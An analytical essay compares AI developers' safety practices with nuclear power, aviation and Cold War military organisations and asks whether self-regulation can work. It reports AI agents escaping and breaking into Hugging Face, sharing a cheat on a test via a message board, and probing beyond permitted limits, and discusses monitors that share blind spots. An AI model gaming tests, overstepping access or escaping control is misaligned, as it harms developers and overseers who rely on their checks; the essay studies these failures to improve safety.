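A US nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at the plant and can shut it down, but American AI developers can train a new model without a licence. After a White House meeting in late September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The Straits Times reported that the measures include internal controls and outside analysts, and that President Trump strongly opposes government regulation of AI.

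The nuclear industry's experience of policing itself is fairly encouraging, but the industry had a regulator's help. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and privately tells company executives how their plants compare with others. The companies took it seriously because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. Even so, the institute complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its managers to change much. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then criticised the company's management to its directors, and two top executives left.

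Even a strong regulator can fail to prevent danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The regulator had let the company postpone an inspection by several weeks. But at Peach Bottom only the regulator could force a shutdown, and nobody has comparable power over most AI training. Kroll and colleagues argue that outside pressure is necessary when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company. The lack of such a regulator undermines the idea that AI developers could match the nuclear industry's results just by adopting its habits.

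### Competition and secrecy

Most American nuclear companies had local monopolies in 1979, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for customers and researchers, and a company that delays a model for safety may lose both. The lessons of other industries still hold under competition, though they are harder to follow. Airlines, for example, compete but still share information about hazards. Armed forces have also cut corners to keep up with an enemy. Kroll and colleagues recount that the pressures of the Cold War led the Navy to shorten the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion and leave out safety work.

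A rule that applies to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to Tom's Hardware. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", though he said the laboratories should close if the experiments had become unsafe. Nvidia sells most of the chips used for training, so it would presumably lose money from a slowdown.

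Developers often say they need to keep the details of an accident secret. They have a better reason than most companies, since an account of how agents escaped may help other agents escape. But they can share lessons without making all the details public. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its assessments of plants private while passing on technical lessons to its members. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally does not fine them for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. AI developers could copy both arrangements, but somebody outside the participating companies would still need to see the full records, because companies that all want to avoid regulation might agree to keep quiet about accidents.

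### Rules that become outdated in months

A nuclear plant's operators can spend a year reviewing a change to its cooling system because the plant will run for decades. Robinson himself describes today's AI systems as far more capable than those of six months earlier. If staff take six months to learn which warning signs matter for one model, the company may be about to replace it by the time they finish. Hospitals that adopted the habits of high-reliability organisations have described programmes lasting eight or nine years, and few people expect AI developers to wait that long.

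A developer can decide today who may halt a test, who must approve a restart and how long an exception may last. These rules do not depend on the model, so they should still make sense for future models. But rules about a particular ability, such as how well a model can hack, need an expiry date and a new test for each model.

Chip design may be a better parallel than a power plant for this part of the work. Chip companies also create new products under intense time pressure, and mistakes can be very expensive. In 1994, Intel set aside $475 million for replacements and other costs because of a flaw in how its Pentium chip divided numbers. Chip companies often employ at least as many engineers to look for faults as to design the chip. However, a faulty chip mainly hurts the company and its customers, so the company has a strong reason to pay for these engineers.

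Developers also partly choose how fast they move, and Robinson thinks they should take the time that careful methods need. If a safety practice cannot keep up with a company's launches, the company could launch less often, although it would need its competitors or a government to cooperate to avoid falling behind.

### Do complex systems fail whatever the culture?

Some scholars would expect Robinson's plan to disappoint even if AI developers were exactly like nuclear plants. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that two features of a system make serious accidents inevitable. The first is complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Complex systems need people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tightly coupled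 systems need strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could do both well.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues thought they had seen organisations run dangerous technology with few accidents. On aircraft carriers, officers gave orders through the usual ranks in quiet periods, but when flying became busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, even if they were junior. The crews also trained constantly and had several people watching each landing. La Porte and Gene Rochlin later objected that they had never claimed such organisations could avoid accidents forever, only that they had far fewer than Perrow's theory implied.

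The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain almost any safety record. An aircraft carrier that has had no serious accident may be reliable or just lucky so far. After an accident, Perrow's critics can say that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

AI development is complex. OpenAI, for example, did not expect its agents to turn an internal server into a message board. But training and testing are more loosely coupled than they look, because a developer can usually stop them without causing harm. A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot after a shutdown, and an aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, whereas pausing a training run mostly just costs money. This is the main advantage AI developers have over the organisations they are supposed to learn from. They lose it once a model has escaped or the company has published it for anyone to copy.

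Perrow's theory also implies that extra safeguards can make things worse by adding complexity. But Kroll and colleagues agree with Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still. For example, a hacking test on isolated machines is simpler and safer than one on connected machines with five monitors.

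### Nuclear weapons and the limits of discipline

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the organisations that had the strongest reasons to be reliable. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified records and interviews to examine how the US military handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The military had money, strict discipline, constant training and several layers of safeguards, and everyone involved knew how bad an accident could be.

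Sagan still found a long series of near misses. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm system was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots believed a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

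In another case a safeguard created the danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 with nuclear bombs flying near its radar base at Thule in Greenland, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have expected in a real attack.

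Sagan's evidence counts strongly against the assumption that running an organisation like the military makes it safe. Defenders of the high-reliability school can reasonably reply that there was no accidental nuclear war, so the layers of protection worked. But several of his cases ended well partly through luck, and a few decades without a catastrophe are not enough to show that the risk was low.

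He also thought military discipline could make it harder to learn from mistakes. Armed forces train people intensely, keep them apart from civilian life and can punish disobedience with prison. This helps commanders enforce rules, but it also encourages loyalty to the unit, secrecy and distrust of outside critics. The Navy's captains in Japan believed they could not refuse a mission, and Holland's co-pilots had few ways to avoid him.

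An AI developer cannot order its researchers to stay, and they can often get a similar job at a competitor. A manager who enforces unpopular precautions may therefore lose people who find them annoying. But employees can also use their freedom to push for more caution. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading experts move between companies according to how seriously they think each one takes safety. This pressure is limited, because a company may become less careful when its most worried employees leave. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought he had almost no chance of success at the speed OpenAI was moving.

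Robinson's demand for "layers of redundancy" also needs to be applied with care. In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways extra layers can fail. The layers may share a weakness, people may relax because they expect someone else to catch the problem, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. All three are possible at an AI developer. Two monitors built from the same model may fail to detect the same trick, and on-call staff may assume that a second team has seen the alert. OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards for the hacking test because it trusted the sandbox.

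### When the staff are AI agents

The last difference is that many of the workers who could take a shortcut at the leading AI developers are AI agents, which now write most of these developers' code and do a growing share of their research. No navy or nuclear company has had to deal with this.

Shortcuts can spread among AI agents as they do among people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had used a message board to help each other cheat on a test. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model behind most of the attack for probing beyond its permitted limits.

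An agent picking up a cheat looks much like a crew learning to shorten a pressure test, but the remedy may differ. A crew pays attention to how its manager reacts, whereas an agent may start cheating after only reading a message that explains how. If so, a developer would do better to close the loophole and restart the agents without any record of the cheat than to add a message saying cheating is wrong.

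In teams of agents, as in human teams, each member may also leave a problem to the others. A developer could try to prevent this by naming one agent as safety lead to check what the others do.

People do less when they think others will act. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. This makes it plausible that naming one person would help in a human team, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of people.

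An AI agent with the title of safety lead may be effective without the powers that a human safety officer needs, because it has no salary or career to lose and no manager to fear, and developers train it to follow instructions. Its success would therefore not show that a title is enough for a person. The space shuttle programme had safety staff, and they stayed largely silent. Similarly, even if agents took no notice when somebody rejected a cheat, managers would still have good reason to reject an employee's shortcut, because people can understand why a rule exists, remember a reprimand for years and worry about the next one.

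Lessons about people may not apply to agents either. Agents running the same model don't form independent opinions, so an agent serving as safety lead may share the blind spots of the agents it is supposed to check. Dietterich suggested that AI systems could monitor the human organisation for problems such as overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. That may still be useful, but after July 2026 a developer would also need people, or at least a different model, to monitor those systems.

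Agents are easier to experiment on than people. A developer could assign safety leads to a random half of 1,000 agent teams and count the violations within days, which nobody has managed to do with human safety officers.
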